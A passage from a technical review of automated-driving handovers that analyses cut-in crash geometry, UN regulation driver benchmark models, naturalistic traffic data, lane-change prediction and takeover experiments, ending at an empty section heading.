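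At very short range, the van may never get in front of the car. Alms and colleagues worked out the geometry for a closing speed that is also 40 km/h, with two vehicles 5 metres long and 1.6 metres apart sideways. If the van's rear is 5 metres ahead of the car's front when it starts to move over at a sideways speed of 1 m/s, the van needs 1.6 seconds to reach the car's path, and the car has completely passed it after 1.35 seconds. At 2 m/s, the van reaches the car's path in 0.8 seconds and the two collide side by side.

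Braking can make such a case worse. Mattas and colleagues simulated cut-ins with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of cautious driving rules from the company Mobileye. In some cases with a small gap and a slow sideways drift, the simulated car braked early and collided with a vehicle that it would have passed safely at a steady speed. The formula for the shortest survivable time to collision assumes that the other vehicle ends up ahead, so it does not cover these cases.

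A cut-in followed by braking is much worse than a cut-in alone. If the van immediately brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s², it stops within 41 metres. The car, braking equally hard after its 0.35-second delay, needs 104. The gap must therefore be at least 63 metres, compared with 14 if the van does not brake. For the average driver, it must be 142. From 25 metres, the automated car hits the van after 1.9 seconds at a closing speed of 48 km/h, up from 40 km/h at the start. The closing speed rises during the delay because only the van is braking, then stays constant because both vehicles slow at the same rate.

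If the van brakes gently, at 2 m/s², the automation can still avoid it but must brake at 5.3 m/s² instead of 2.9, which counts as an emergency manoeuvre. The United Nations rules do not absolutely require the system to avoid either collision. The cut-in formula assumes that the other vehicle holds its speed, and the separate duty to stop behind a braking vehicle does not cover one that has just cut in too close.

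Wet or icy roads lengthen the braking term for both the automation and the driver. If the tyres can deliver only 4 m/s², the automation needs 19 metres and the average driver 46. The automation can still avoid the 25-metre cut-in, which takes only 2.9 m/s². On snow, with 2 m/s² available, it needs 35 metres and would hit the van, though at 22 km/h instead of 40. An automated car has to slow down for bad weather, which reduces the closing speed and with it both terms of the required gap. A slippery road does not change the 2.37-second difference between automation and driver.

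A driver who is already watching the road has a realistic chance of avoiding the collision. In one of the regulation's models of an attentive driver, perceiving the risk takes 0.4 seconds and starting to brake takes another 0.75. With this total delay of 1.15 seconds, the driver can avoid a collision only if the time to collision is at least 2.1 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 23 metres. Such a driver could avoid the van at 25 metres, but only by braking at about 5 m/s², about 1.7 times as hard as the automation would need to. The handover is therefore impossible for a driver who is looking away, as Level 3 permits. At Level 2, where the driver must watch the road, avoiding a collision in the same cut-in is difficult but possible.

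Steering does not make the handover work either, because the cars would collide before the average driver touched the wheel. The automation can sometimes swerve, provided its sensors show that the neighbouring lane is free.

Reconstructions of real crashes also suggest that much depends on how early the braking starts. Solin (2025), in *Assessing the crash avoidance potential of cut-in crashes*, simulated cut-in crashes from Volvo Cars' accident database and changed only how the car behind braked. An idealised model, designed to react earlier and brake harder than any real car could, avoided every crash that Solin classed as frontal. Two models of human drivers avoided 38.5 and 81.8 per cent of them. Solin could not tell whether this difference reflects how people drive or how well the models represent them. The idealised model could not prevent every crash outside the frontal group, possibly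 because some of the vehicles started almost alongside each other.

### Counting the braking time

In *A method to assess the safety implications of authority transitions*, Papadimitriou, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2024) share the objection behind Tanshi and Söffker's takeover buffer, that a takeover should not be judged by the driver's first response alone. They calculate a safety margin by subtracting the "time to control" from the "safe time budget". The time to control is the takeover time plus the time the driver then spends braking, until the braking eases to 2 m/s². The safe time budget is the time to collision at the moment of the warning, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. They class a margin below 0.9 seconds as a critical conflict and a negative one as a crash. The 0.9 seconds come from a rule of thumb that drivers should leave one car length for every 16 km/h.

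They tested the measures on data from a simulated 11-kilometre motorway with a busy on-ramp, where some of the cars drove in closely spaced, radio-linked platoons. Drivers braked for 1.02 seconds on average. In one run with 80 per cent automated cars, the conventional comparison of takeover time and time budget identified no critical conflicts, while the new margin identified three, one of them a crash. The result depends on some rough inputs, including fixed takeover times. For 3-second budgets they used 1.14 seconds, a figure based on a single experiment in Eriksson's review. They also lacked access to the data needed for a sensitivity analysis. Still, it is clearly right to include the time the manoeuvre takes.

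The safe time budget for the van at 25 metres is 2.25 seconds. The average driver's time to control is 2.72 plus 1.02, or 3.74 seconds, so the margin is −1.49 seconds and the measure predicts a crash.

The prediction is correct here, but the margin is too pessimistic in general because it counts the whole braking time. As the derivation above shows, braking at a constant rate reduces the time to collision by only half the braking time. For example, the automation at its 14-metre limit brakes for 1.85 seconds after a delay of 0.35, so its time to control is about 2.2 seconds against a safe time budget of 1.28. The margin is −0.9 seconds, yet there is no collision. Papadimitriou and colleagues do call their method conservative, and a cautious measure may be better for screening simulated traffic. Counting only half the braking time would make the margin consistent with the mechanics, at least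 while the vehicle ahead keeps its speed. The average driver behind the van would then need 3.23 seconds and still be about a second short.

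## Traffic recordings: how cut-ins unfold and how attentive drivers respond

The van that pulled in 25 metres ahead while driving 40 km/h slower was an invented example. Recordings of real traffic show how common such cut-ins are and how drivers respond to them. These recordings come from drones over motorways, cameras in volunteers' cars and the sensors of automated cars.

### Most cut-ins are harmless

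Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 nine-second recordings from Waymo's automated cars on American highways and main roads. They counted a lane change as a cut-in if the vehicle entered the lane within 25 metres of the car behind.

| At lane entry | Ahead of a Waymo car (706 cut-ins) | Ahead of a human-driven car (3,172 cut-ins) |
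|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.6 m | 9.6 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the vehicle cutting in | 52 km/h | 38 km/h |
| Median time to collision, where one exists | 10.2 s | 8.3 s |

A gap of 7.6 metres would mean a crash at a closing speed of 40 km/h, because even the automation needs 14 metres. But in 91.4 per cent of the cut-ins ahead of a Waymo car, the other vehicle was at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was not shrinking. The other 61 cut-ins had a median time to collision of 10.2 seconds, so at most about 31 of the 706 vehicles, or 4 per cent, entered the lane with less than 10 seconds to a collision. Alhuraish and colleagues describe the vehicles cutting in ahead of the Waymo as having a higher closing speed, but under their own definition a positive speed difference means the vehicle is pulling away.

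The exact gap lengths may also be unreliable. The median of the smallest distance during the manoeuvre is 12.1 metres, which is more than the median gap at lane entry and should be impossible if both distances run from bumper to bumper. The difference between the two groups is probably more reliable than the exact lengths, and it persisted when Alhuraish and colleagues compared cases at similar speeds. They suggest that drivers may exploit an automated car's caution or simply trust it to brake.

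A cut-in that starts out harmless can become dangerous. In one recording, a faster vehicle began changing lanes 12 metres ahead of the Waymo. It braked as it crossed into the Waymo's lane. By the time it had settled there, 2.5 seconds after it began to move over, the gap was 5 metres and the time to collision was 1.1 seconds. The Waymo slowed and the danger passed within 3 seconds.

That lane change lasted 2.5 seconds. The study's median duration of 0.6 seconds covers only the last part of the manoeuvre, from crossing into the lane to settling in it. A vehicle moving sideways at 1 m/s takes 3.5 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide.

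### How rare the sharp ones are

The best-known motorway recordings are highD, a set of drone videos from six places near Cologne. They cover about 110,000 vehicles and 45,000 kilometres of driving, in daylight and sunshine. Mattas and colleagues searched them for cut-ins in which the time to collision fell to 5 seconds or less at any moment, and found 99, or very roughly one for every 450 kilometres. In most of these cut-ins the closing speed was below 36 km/h, and none ended in a collision.

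Few of the 99 cut-ins were as sharp as the van's. Mattas and colleagues replayed them with a simulated car that followed the regulation's avoidance formula. It crashed in 14 cases, or about one per 3,200 kilometres. This count is small and uncertain, and it depends on the definition of a cut-in, which researchers haven't agreed on. *Why Studying Cut-ins?* (2024), which also uses highD, repeats its comparison of cut-ins and other lane changes with several different gap limits.

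Events this rare still add up over a whole country. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) puts the number of reported lane-change crashes in the United States at 240,000 to 610,000 a year, with about 60,000 injuries.

### Two models of a careful driver

Annex 3 of the United Nations regulation offers two computer models of a "competent and careful" human driver as guidance on which of these cut-ins an automated car should be able to survive. An engineer simulates a cut-in using one of the models. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the cut-in counts as preventable and the automated car should avoid it too. If the simulated driver crashes, the cut-in counts as unpreventable, although under the regulation automation should still manage some of these cases. The simulated drivers in both models watch the road throughout and respond only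 by braking, so they do not represent a Level 3 driver who has just put down a book.

Model 1 reacts to an emergency, braking only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. It does not respond to a neighbouring vehicle until that vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, since drivers normally wander that much. After the delays already mentioned, 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, the braking takes another 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²).

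Model 2, which Mattas and colleagues designed, anticipates. It works in three steps:

1. It checks whether the paths will cross. It divides the sideways distance to the other vehicle by that vehicle's sideways speed, which gives the time until the vehicle is in the car's path. If the car cannot pass the vehicle completely within that time, with 0.1 seconds to spare, there is a risk.
2. It rates the gap with two scores between 0 and 1. The first, *P*, covers the possibility that the other vehicle suddenly brakes hard. It is 0 if the car could then stop in time by braking at 4 m/s², and 1 if even 6 m/s² would be too little. The second, *C*, does the same for the danger that already exists at the current closing speed.
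3. It brakes after 0.75 seconds, at *P* × 4 m/s² if *C* is 0, and otherwise at 4 + 2 × *C* m/s².

Model 2 therefore starts braking much earlier. If the van is 100 metres ahead in the next lane and 1.6 metres to the side, any drift towards the car faster than 0.16 m/s triggers step 1. The gap gives a *P* of about 0.68, so the model brakes at 2.7 m/s². *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026) summarises measurements of ordinary driving without lane changes, in which sideways speed stayed below 0.17 m/s in 90 per cent of the driving, so a good deal of harmless drifting is faster than the trigger.

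### The models against real drivers

Mattas and colleagues tested both models on the 99 severe cut-ins. Every human driver had avoided a collision, so a good model should have classed all 99 as preventable. Model 2 did, but model 1 crashed in nine. The human drivers in those nine cases never had to brake harder than 3 m/s² because they started slowing down early. In several recordings, the driver behind eased off a few seconds before the other vehicle reached the line. According to Mattas and colleagues, a study of about 200 cut-ins from the Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study also found that drivers predicted the danger and acted beforehand.

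Early braking can be unnecessary. Mattas and colleagues measured how often this happened in 243,897 pairs of vehicles that drove in adjacent lanes and never left them. Model 1 braked for the neighbour in 3 of these pairs and model 2 in 15,782, or 6.5 per cent. Most of model 2's braking was gentle, and the real drivers slowed at some point, for any reason, in 190,063 of the pairs.

Those recordings show everyday driving, whereas Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) studied near-crashes in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. They used video from SHRP2, an American project in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar for two years, to reconstruct 38 cut-ins in which the driver behind had to brake suddenly. They then removed the driver's braking, let the car continue at constant speed, and put each benchmark model in the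 driver's place. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 cut-ins would have ended in a crash.

| Test | Human drivers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 99 severe highD cut-ins | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Braking for a neighbour that stayed in its lane (243,897 pairs) | Cause unknown | 3 | 15,782 |
| Collisions in 38 near-crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median start of braking in the near-crashes | Reference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
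| Share that braked while the other vehicle was still wholly in its lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

Model 1 crashed in three near-crashes in which the other vehicle moved sideways quickly. It waits until the vehicle has moved a fixed distance sideways and then waits a fixed time, however fast the vehicle is moving across. Model 2 avoided every crash, but in five cases it braked more than 2 seconds before the human did, and it once braked for a vehicle that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that Model 1 is not careful enough and that Model 2 is too careful to be a realistic model of a human driver.

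The sample favors the human drivers in one respect, because a near-crash is by definition a crash that somebody avoided. The effect is probably small, since only three of the 685 SHRP2 events from which the 38 came were crashes. Olleja and colleagues also left out drivers whom SHRP2's analysts had recorded as distracted, which suits a test of attentive driving. On the other hand, two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and a driver who saw the danger early and slowed gently would not have set off the recording triggers. Olleja and colleagues suspect that their drivers were, on balance, no better than average. If so, a model of a careful driver should at least match these drivers, and model 1 does not.

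In his later thesis, Olleja attributes both faults to the models' failure to represent urgency and surprise as people experience them. He also warns that developers may treat the models as the target, although the regulation offers them only as guidance. A third model, which Engström and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts the reaction time when events differ from what a driver would have expected. Olleja finds it promising but notes that it accounts for surprise but not urgency.

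The most useful result for takeovers is that 63 per cent of attentive drivers had begun to brake while the other vehicle was still entirely in its own lane. The median driver started braking when it was 0.23 metres short of the line. These drivers avoided the crash largely by reading the traffic beforehand. Someone looking at a phone cannot do that, and a takeover request issued when the vehicle reaches the line would come too late to make up for it.

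### Can the car see the cut-in coming?

The main objection to the claim that a cut-in leaves no time budget is that if people can anticipate one, perhaps a machine can too, early enough to wake the driver. The car could look for clues in the other vehicle's indicator, its sideways drift and the surrounding traffic.

Olleja describes an analysis of 1,073 signalled lane changes on Gothenburg's urban motorway. Drivers typically began to move over shortly after switching the indicator on, and rarely gave other road users enough warning. The analysis excluded drivers who cut in without signalling, who give no indicator warning at all.

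Sideways drift is the most dependable sign of a lane change, but it comes late. Olleja and his co-workers found that a sideways speed of 0.15 m/s was the best threshold for detecting the start of a lane change, though it still produced some false alarms. Thresholds of 0.20 m/s or more were no longer useful because vehicles were already close to the line by the time they reached that speed.

Predicting lane changes further ahead requires the traffic context, such as a slow lorry in front of the neighbouring car and a free space beside it. In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) trained statistical models on highD to predict lane changes over horizons of 1 to 6 seconds. Accuracy fell with each added second. The vehicle's own motion was the strongest predictor at every horizon. Information about neighbouring vehicles helped mainly at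 the longer horizons, and only in one of the two types of model. Kılınç and colleagues also point out that human drivers change their intentions abruptly, which no model can foresee.

Other teams found the same decline. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) reports a macro F1 score on highD of 0.95 at 1 second, 0.93 at 2 seconds and 0.89 at 3 seconds. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed lane changes and false alarms. The drop is steeper on exiD, which covers traffic around motorway ramps, where drivers keep adjusting their plans as gaps open and close. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) reports that accuracy on exiD falls from 96 per cent at 1 second to 81 per cent at 3 seconds. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026), which uses American motorway recordings, also shows every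 method improving as the lane change approaches.

These scores are easy to overrate. In the highD samples of the *Multi-Scenario* study, moments without a lane change outnumber left and right changes by about 29 to 1 to 1, so a program that always predicts "no change" would be right 94 per cent of the time. Suppose a better program detects 90 per cent of lane changes and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the other moments. Nearly half of its alarms would still be false, and most of the correct ones would be for harmless lane changes. The prediction horizons are easy to overrate too. Kılınç and colleagues count a 4-second prediction as correct if the lane change comes at any time within those 4 seconds, so the actual warning may be shorter.

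None of these studies reports the number of false alarms per hour of driving, which a designer would need. The closest figure is for model 2, which reacted needlessly about 160 times for each of the 99 severe cut-ins in the same recordings.

### Earlier braking or an earlier handover?

In the most favourable case, prediction gives a driver time to act. If the car predicts the van's lane change 2.5 seconds before the van reaches the line, 25 metres ahead, the time budget grows from 2.25 to 4.75 seconds. The average driver, who needs 3.65 seconds in all, could then avoid the crash, but a driver who takes 5 seconds to respond would still not have braked by the time of impact. The budget is also shorter than 5 seconds, the lowest that any experimenter in the earlier review recommended. A 7-second budget would require a prediction 4.75 seconds ahead, and a 10-second budget one 7.75 seconds ahead,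 which is beyond the longest horizon that Kılınç and colleagues tested.

The automation can do far more with the same 2.5 seconds. When it makes the prediction, the van is 53 metres ahead. After its usual delay of 0.35 seconds, the car can match the van's speed and keep a 5-metre gap by braking at 1.4 m/s². If it waits until the van is in its lane, it has to brake at 3.8 m/s². Once the car has matched the van's speed, the driver has no emergency to take over. If the van never changes lanes, a second of the gentler braking slows the car by 5 km/h, whereas a mistaken takeover request interrupts the driver for nothing and adds to the false alarms that drivers may learn to ignore.

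Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction*, tested earlier braking in CARLA, a driving simulator for automated cars. A vehicle stuck behind a slower one merged abruptly into the automated car's lane. When the automated car responded only after the vehicle had entered its lane, it began braking 0.97 seconds before it crashed. When it predicted the merge about 2.5 seconds before the vehicle crossed the line, it began braking roughly 3.5 seconds before the moment of that crash. It avoided the collision, and its peak braking was 4.4 m/s² instead of 6.4. Where a third lane was free, it could change lanes and hardly had to brake.

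The comparison uses only one representative run for each strategy, and the car without prediction was a weak baseline, since even model 1 starts to react before the other vehicle is in the lane. Earlier braking also made the ride only slightly more comfortable. A standard measure of the vibration passengers feel fell from 1.52 to 1.42 m/s², and both values count as uncomfortable.

Prediction is likely to be weakest for the cut-ins that matter most. The programs learn mainly from ordinary lane changes, in which drivers drift across at a regular pace, and sharp cut-ins are rare in the training data. A driver who swerves to avoid something gives almost no clue beforehand, so the car may have only about a second between the first visible movement and full braking. The car also needs reliable probabilities to brake in proportion to the risk. Kılınç and colleagues checked whether events their model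 rated 80 per cent likely happened about 80 per cent of the time, and corrected the ratings where they did not.

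## Experiments in which the hazard arrives without usable warning

When prediction fails, there is no warning before the hazard appears. Experimenters usually reproduce this with a cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead swerves out of the lane and reveals a stationary object it had been hiding. A cut-out is easier to stage safely than a cut-in because the object can be an inflatable car.

### An obstacle three seconds away

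In *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) staged a cut-out on a rural-road test track near Gothenburg. They recruited 56 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving, and 48 provided usable data. The participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that seemed to drive itself, but a second person drove it from the back seat with a hidden steering wheel and pedals.

The participant's car followed 2 seconds behind a robot-controlled Volvo at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes the Volvo changed lanes and revealed an inflatable car about 3 seconds, or 60 metres, ahead. The participant's car did not brake or steer to avoid it.

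In two groups, the car drove itself as a Level 3 system would, and participants could read or use a phone or tablet. Seventeen of them received a takeover request 9 seconds before the obstacle and 16 received it 18 seconds before. The remaining 15 received no warning and drove with adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance to the car ahead but leaves the steering to the driver.

Nobody crashed.

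| | Cruise control, no request | Request at 9 s | Request at 18 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the obstacle before the reveal | 15 of 15 | 6 of 17 | 12 of 16 |
| Lead car's swerve to first steering | 0.47 s | 0.75 s | 0.65 s |
| Time left when steering began | 2.8 s | 2.5 s | 3.2 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 2.1 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |

Some drivers noticed the obstacle early because it was briefly visible from the crest of a hill, about 11 seconds before they reached it. Drivers who received the early request had more time to look around, and they slowed down a little before the obstacle came into view.

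The result is encouraging for planned handovers, but both requests came well before the emergency. By the time the lead car swerved, all 33 drivers who had received a request had their hands on the wheel and had switched the automation off. They took about as long to do this after a late request as after an early one. The average driver looked at the dashboard display after 0.8 seconds, put a hand on the wheel after 2.7, looked at the road after about 3, and switched off the automation after 4 to 5. If the request had come at the reveal, three seconds before the obstacle, the average driver would have touched the wheel with only 0.3 seconds left. A visible danger would probably have hurried some drivers, and this car required them to hold down two buttons for 0.6 seconds, which not every car does. Even so, three seconds is too short for preparations that took the average driver 4 to 5.

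In Gold's simulator, drivers returning from automation accelerated two to three times as hard as manual drivers. In Pipkorn and colleagues' experiment, they accelerated at most about 1.2 times as hard as the cruise-control group. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that Gold's drivers did worse because they received the takeover request at the same instant the crash scene appeared. They acknowledge that their own shortest time budget was longer than Gold's, which may explain some of the improvement.

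Three drivers in the early group needed 10 seconds or more to switch off the automation. One of them had been using a phone and a notebook with both feet up on the seat. Pipkorn and colleagues think these three would probably have responded too late, or even crashed, if they had been in the late group.

### The same obstacle without a request

The scenario came from an earlier series of experiments, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). In these, 76 people supervised a highly reliable Level 2 system for 30 minutes before the lead car swerved to avoid an inflatable car or a garbage bag. The system gave no warning and did not react. Twenty-one drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it.

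Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the videos of these drivers in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. All but one of the 76 participants looked at the road throughout the last 2 seconds. The median driver showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, so most had seen it well before the reveal. Yet none of the drivers who crashed braked, about half never steered, and a third never put a hand on the wheel.

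The drivers who crashed had seen the danger, but nearly all of them said afterwards that they had thought the car would deal with it, although the experimenters had told them beforehand that it might not react to objects in its lane. Requiring participants to keep their hands on the wheel did not prevent crashes or make them steer earlier. Nine of the 30 who had to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. Llaneras, Cannon and Green did find a benefit when a car drifted out of its lane without warning, where a driver holding the wheel may feel the error and correct it.

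All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust in the system's ability to handle the situation. None of the 26 with low trust crashed. Participants rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their ratings. Steering times are less open to this objection. The median high-trust driver began to steer 1.1 seconds before the object, and the median low-trust driver began 1.9 seconds before.

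The drivers with cruise control received no warning either, and none of them crashed. If their true crash rate had also been 28 per cent, the chance of all 15 avoiding a crash would have been less than 1 per cent. Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the difference to the steering. People who have been steering for half an hour have no reason to expect the car to swerve for them, whereas someone supervising a Level 2 system may well expect it. A takeover request also makes clear who must act, but only if it comes early enough.

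### Cut-ins and silent failures

Evidence on cut-ins comes from simulators. Larsson, Kircher and Hultgren (2014), in *Learning from experience*, compared how 31 drivers responded to a cut-in without assistance, with adaptive cruise control, and with cruise control plus automatic steering. Both kinds of assistance slowed the response, but automatic steering added no further delay. The delay was smaller among the 21 participants who already used adaptive cruise control than among the 10 newcomers. Larsson and colleagues conclude that drivers who use such a system learn its limits and also how to respond to hazards while using it. This learning probably helps most with everyday cut-ins, because drivers meet sharp ones too rarely to get much practice, and drivers who are reading get none.

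Related experiments study silent failures, in which the automation misses a hazard or malfunctions and keeps driving without a takeover request. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) exposed each of 48 drivers to six such failures on a simulated city route. In one, a parked car pulled out and merged abruptly into the lane, much like a cut-in. In others, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle or an advertising board. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds beforehand.

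The drivers did not take over in 32 of 218 recorded events, or about one in seven. They did worse at night and when the hazard was initially hidden. Some drivers saw a windscreen display that marked the objects the car had detected, showed its planned path, or both. Marking the detected objects improved drivers' awareness of the situation, but Wang and colleagues found no significant direct effect of the displays on whether drivers took over.

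The other six in seven events count as successes, although the simulator paused as soon as the driver steered or braked, so nobody had to complete the manoeuvre. Drivers took over with an average lead time of 1.1 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 6 m/s² must start braking about 1.2 seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle to stop in time, so some of these drivers would probably have hit the hazard.

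In *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022), the automation failed by pressing the accelerator while following another car. Five of 24 drivers who had left the speed entirely to the automation hit the car ahead. With haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation act on the control together and the driver feels its forces, the gap never came close to zero, presumably because these drivers were already involved in controlling the speed when the system failed.

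Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and Forcolin (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, compared adaptive cruise control with ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed. When the car ahead braked and the adaptive system silently failed, its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control. Again, this is probably because drivers who expect the system to brake let the car ahead get closer before they intervene.

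An earlier experiment, *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015), found that users' reactions to a failure depended on how they understood the system, not on how much they trusted it. The Gothenburg track experiment did find a link between trust and crashes, but its participants rated their trust in the automation to handle that one conflict, which is close to saying what they expected it to do. A driver can trust cruise control in general and still know that it ignores stationary vehicles.

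Automatic steering also seems to affect how drivers steer after a takeover. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* summarises an experiment in which Navarro and colleagues had people avoid an obstacle. After taking over from automatic steering, drivers moved further sideways and came closer to a collision than when they drove manually throughout. While the car steers, drivers stop using what they see to guide their hands, and the link between seeing and steering may take time to recover.

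| Experiment | Situation | Signal to the driver | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor and colleagues | Supervising Level 2, object revealed 3 s ahead | None | 21 of 76 crashed |
| Pipkorn and colleagues | Steering with adaptive cruise control, same reveal | None | 0 of 15 crashed |
| Pipkorn and colleagues | Free to look away until the request, same reveal | Request 6 s or 15 s before the reveal | 0 of 33 crashed |
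| *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* | Automation accelerates towards the car ahead | None | 5 of 24 crashed |
| Wang and colleagues | Supervising Level 2 in a city, missed hazards | None | No takeover in 32 of 218 events |

### Eyes on the road and eyes off it

Attentive drivers who know they must act react quickly. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin in which drivers without another task reacted within 0.8 to 1.8 seconds when they had 3 to 5 seconds before the hazard. The 0.47 seconds in the cruise-control group was even shorter, partly because all 15 drivers already knew the obstacle was there.

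A driver who is looking away must first look up at the road. When 33 people on the Gothenburg track received a takeover request, 17 were looking at a book, phone or other task, 11 at the road and five elsewhere. On average the group took about 3 seconds to look at the road. In a silent failure, no signal prompts the driver to look up. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Louw and colleagues in which the lane-keeping system failed silently, and drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often.

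When the van pulls in 25 metres ahead, the attentive driver modelled in the United Nations regulation has less than 0.2 seconds to spare, so a glance at the speedometer as the van moves over could cause a collision.

Drivers need to look at the road to be ready for a hazard, but looking does not guarantee that they are ready. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), Tivesten and colleagues studied 54 drivers from the Gothenburg experiments, looking for early signs of a crash in the half-hour before the obstacle appeared. Crash risk was higher among drivers who looked at the road too little, stared fixedly at its centre, or responded slowly to reminders to pay attention. Looking at the road too little was the most common of these patterns, occurring in 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed. Because some at-risk drivers stare at the centre of the road, a camera that checks only whether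 the driver faces forward would miss them.

The cut-in experiments mostly tested drivers who were supposed to be watching, so their results are a best case for Level 3. If more than a quarter of people looking straight at an obstacle fail to avoid it, a driver who has to put down a book is unlikely to do better with the same 3 seconds.

### What a warning can add in the last three seconds

An urgent warning mainly shortens the time drivers take to notice a problem. On the Gothenburg track, drivers took 0.8 seconds to look at the display but 2.7 seconds to put a hand on the wheel. Even if a warning eliminated the first delay, most of the second would remain.

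The choice of signal still matters. The meta-analysis showed that drivers respond faster to sound or vibration than to a purely visual signal. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, cite work by McNabb showing that drivers respond faster to two or three kinds of signal together than to one. But if a car already uses a loud tone, adding a vibrating seat can probably save only a few tenths of a second.

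A few tenths of a second can decide whether an attentive driver avoids a collision. If the van pulls in 20 metres ahead instead of 25, the time to collision is 1.8 seconds, and the regulation's attentive driver, who needs 2.1, hits it. If a warning makes this driver brake 0.3 seconds sooner, the car just avoids the van. The same 0.3 seconds would shorten a distracted driver's average takeover time from 2.72 to 2.42 seconds, which is still 0.6 seconds after the impact.

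A brake pulse, a brief braking that the driver feels, also slows the car. Half a second at 3 m/s² reduces the closing speed by 1.5 m/s, about an eighth of the van's 11.1 m/s. But if the sensor data are reliable enough to justify braking for half a second, the car could keep braking, which would help far more than the driver's response to the pulse.

A more urgent message does not necessarily produce a faster response. According to studies that Li and colleagues review, people rate "Danger, take over" as more urgent than "Please take over", and fast speech as more urgent than slow speech, but these ratings do not measure response times. Lin found that cutting the time budget from 5 seconds to 3 or 4 did not change reaction times but made drivers accelerate, brake or steer significantly harder. In Li's experiment, which used the "Danger" message, drivers in light traffic reversed the steering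 wheel about 50 per cent more often with a 3-second budget than with a 5-second one. Some may have been startled into overcorrecting, or they may have had less room.

A warning can also direct attention to the wrong place. After the takeover request on the Gothenburg track, 26 of the 33 drivers looked at the dashboard display first. That is harmless with 9 seconds left, and may even help them understand the situation, but with 2 seconds left they need to look at the van.

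The control used to take over can also add delay. Karimi and colleagues had 30 people travel at 110 km/h in a simulator until two crashed vehicles appeared round a bend, 5 seconds ahead. Each driver could take over in only one way, either with the pedals, by steering or by pressing a button. The pedals generally gave the fastest and safest takeovers. Drivers who had to press the button took longest and came closest to a collision. Pressing a button doesn't avoid the obstacle, so the driver then has to perform a second action.

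If the car responds to such a hazard by itself, the driver might interfere. The evidence is reassuring but limited. In *Do you trust me?*, a car swerved around a suddenly revealed hazard after participants had ridden in it for a couple of hours on public roads, and most did not intervene. An experimenter in the back seat was steering, so the manoeuvre may not have felt exactly like automation. The participants who did not intervene were passive, like the drivers who hit the garbage bag, but here this was safe because the car avoided the hazard.

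### Surprise works only once

After one emergency, participants expect another, so experimenters can either show each person a single hazard and collect little data, or show several and lose the surprise.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 participants each drove eight automated trials of under two minutes, and in every trial the car headed for a motorcycle without warning. The experimenters varied which motorcycle it was, but they also told participants to expect failures. This design suits the study's purpose, which was to compare ways of sharing control, but it reveals little about the first failure after months of trouble-free driving. Wang's drivers also had repeated failures, one in practice and then six more.

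Karimi and colleagues, by contrast, showed the crash scene only once, on the final drive. They compared three controls with about ten people each, so a single crash changes a group's crash rate by about 10 percentage points. An experimenter would need about 130 drivers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a warning halved the crash rate from 28 to 14 per cent, and each driver could be surprised only once, after perhaps half an hour of driving. None of the 17 drivers who received the late request crashed, but with so few drivers the true rate could still be as high as 16 per cent.

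For ethical reasons, researchers also cannot send a real van into the path of someone who is reading, so participants on a track meet an inflatable car or a bag on an otherwise empty road, with an experimenter in the back seat. A driver might judge that a bag is safe to hit, but this cannot explain most of the crashes, because eight of the 30 people who faced the inflatable car hit it too.

Simulators allow more dangerous scenarios, and their designers can make the failures realistic. For *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, researchers drove cars with VW's Travel Assist and Tesla's Autopilot along a winding country road, then programmed the recorded behaviour into the simulator. Pipkorn and colleagues recommend checking their findings against recordings of ordinary driving, where the hazards are real and nobody has told the driver to expect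 one.

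## Vehicles in use: handovers and crashes on public roads

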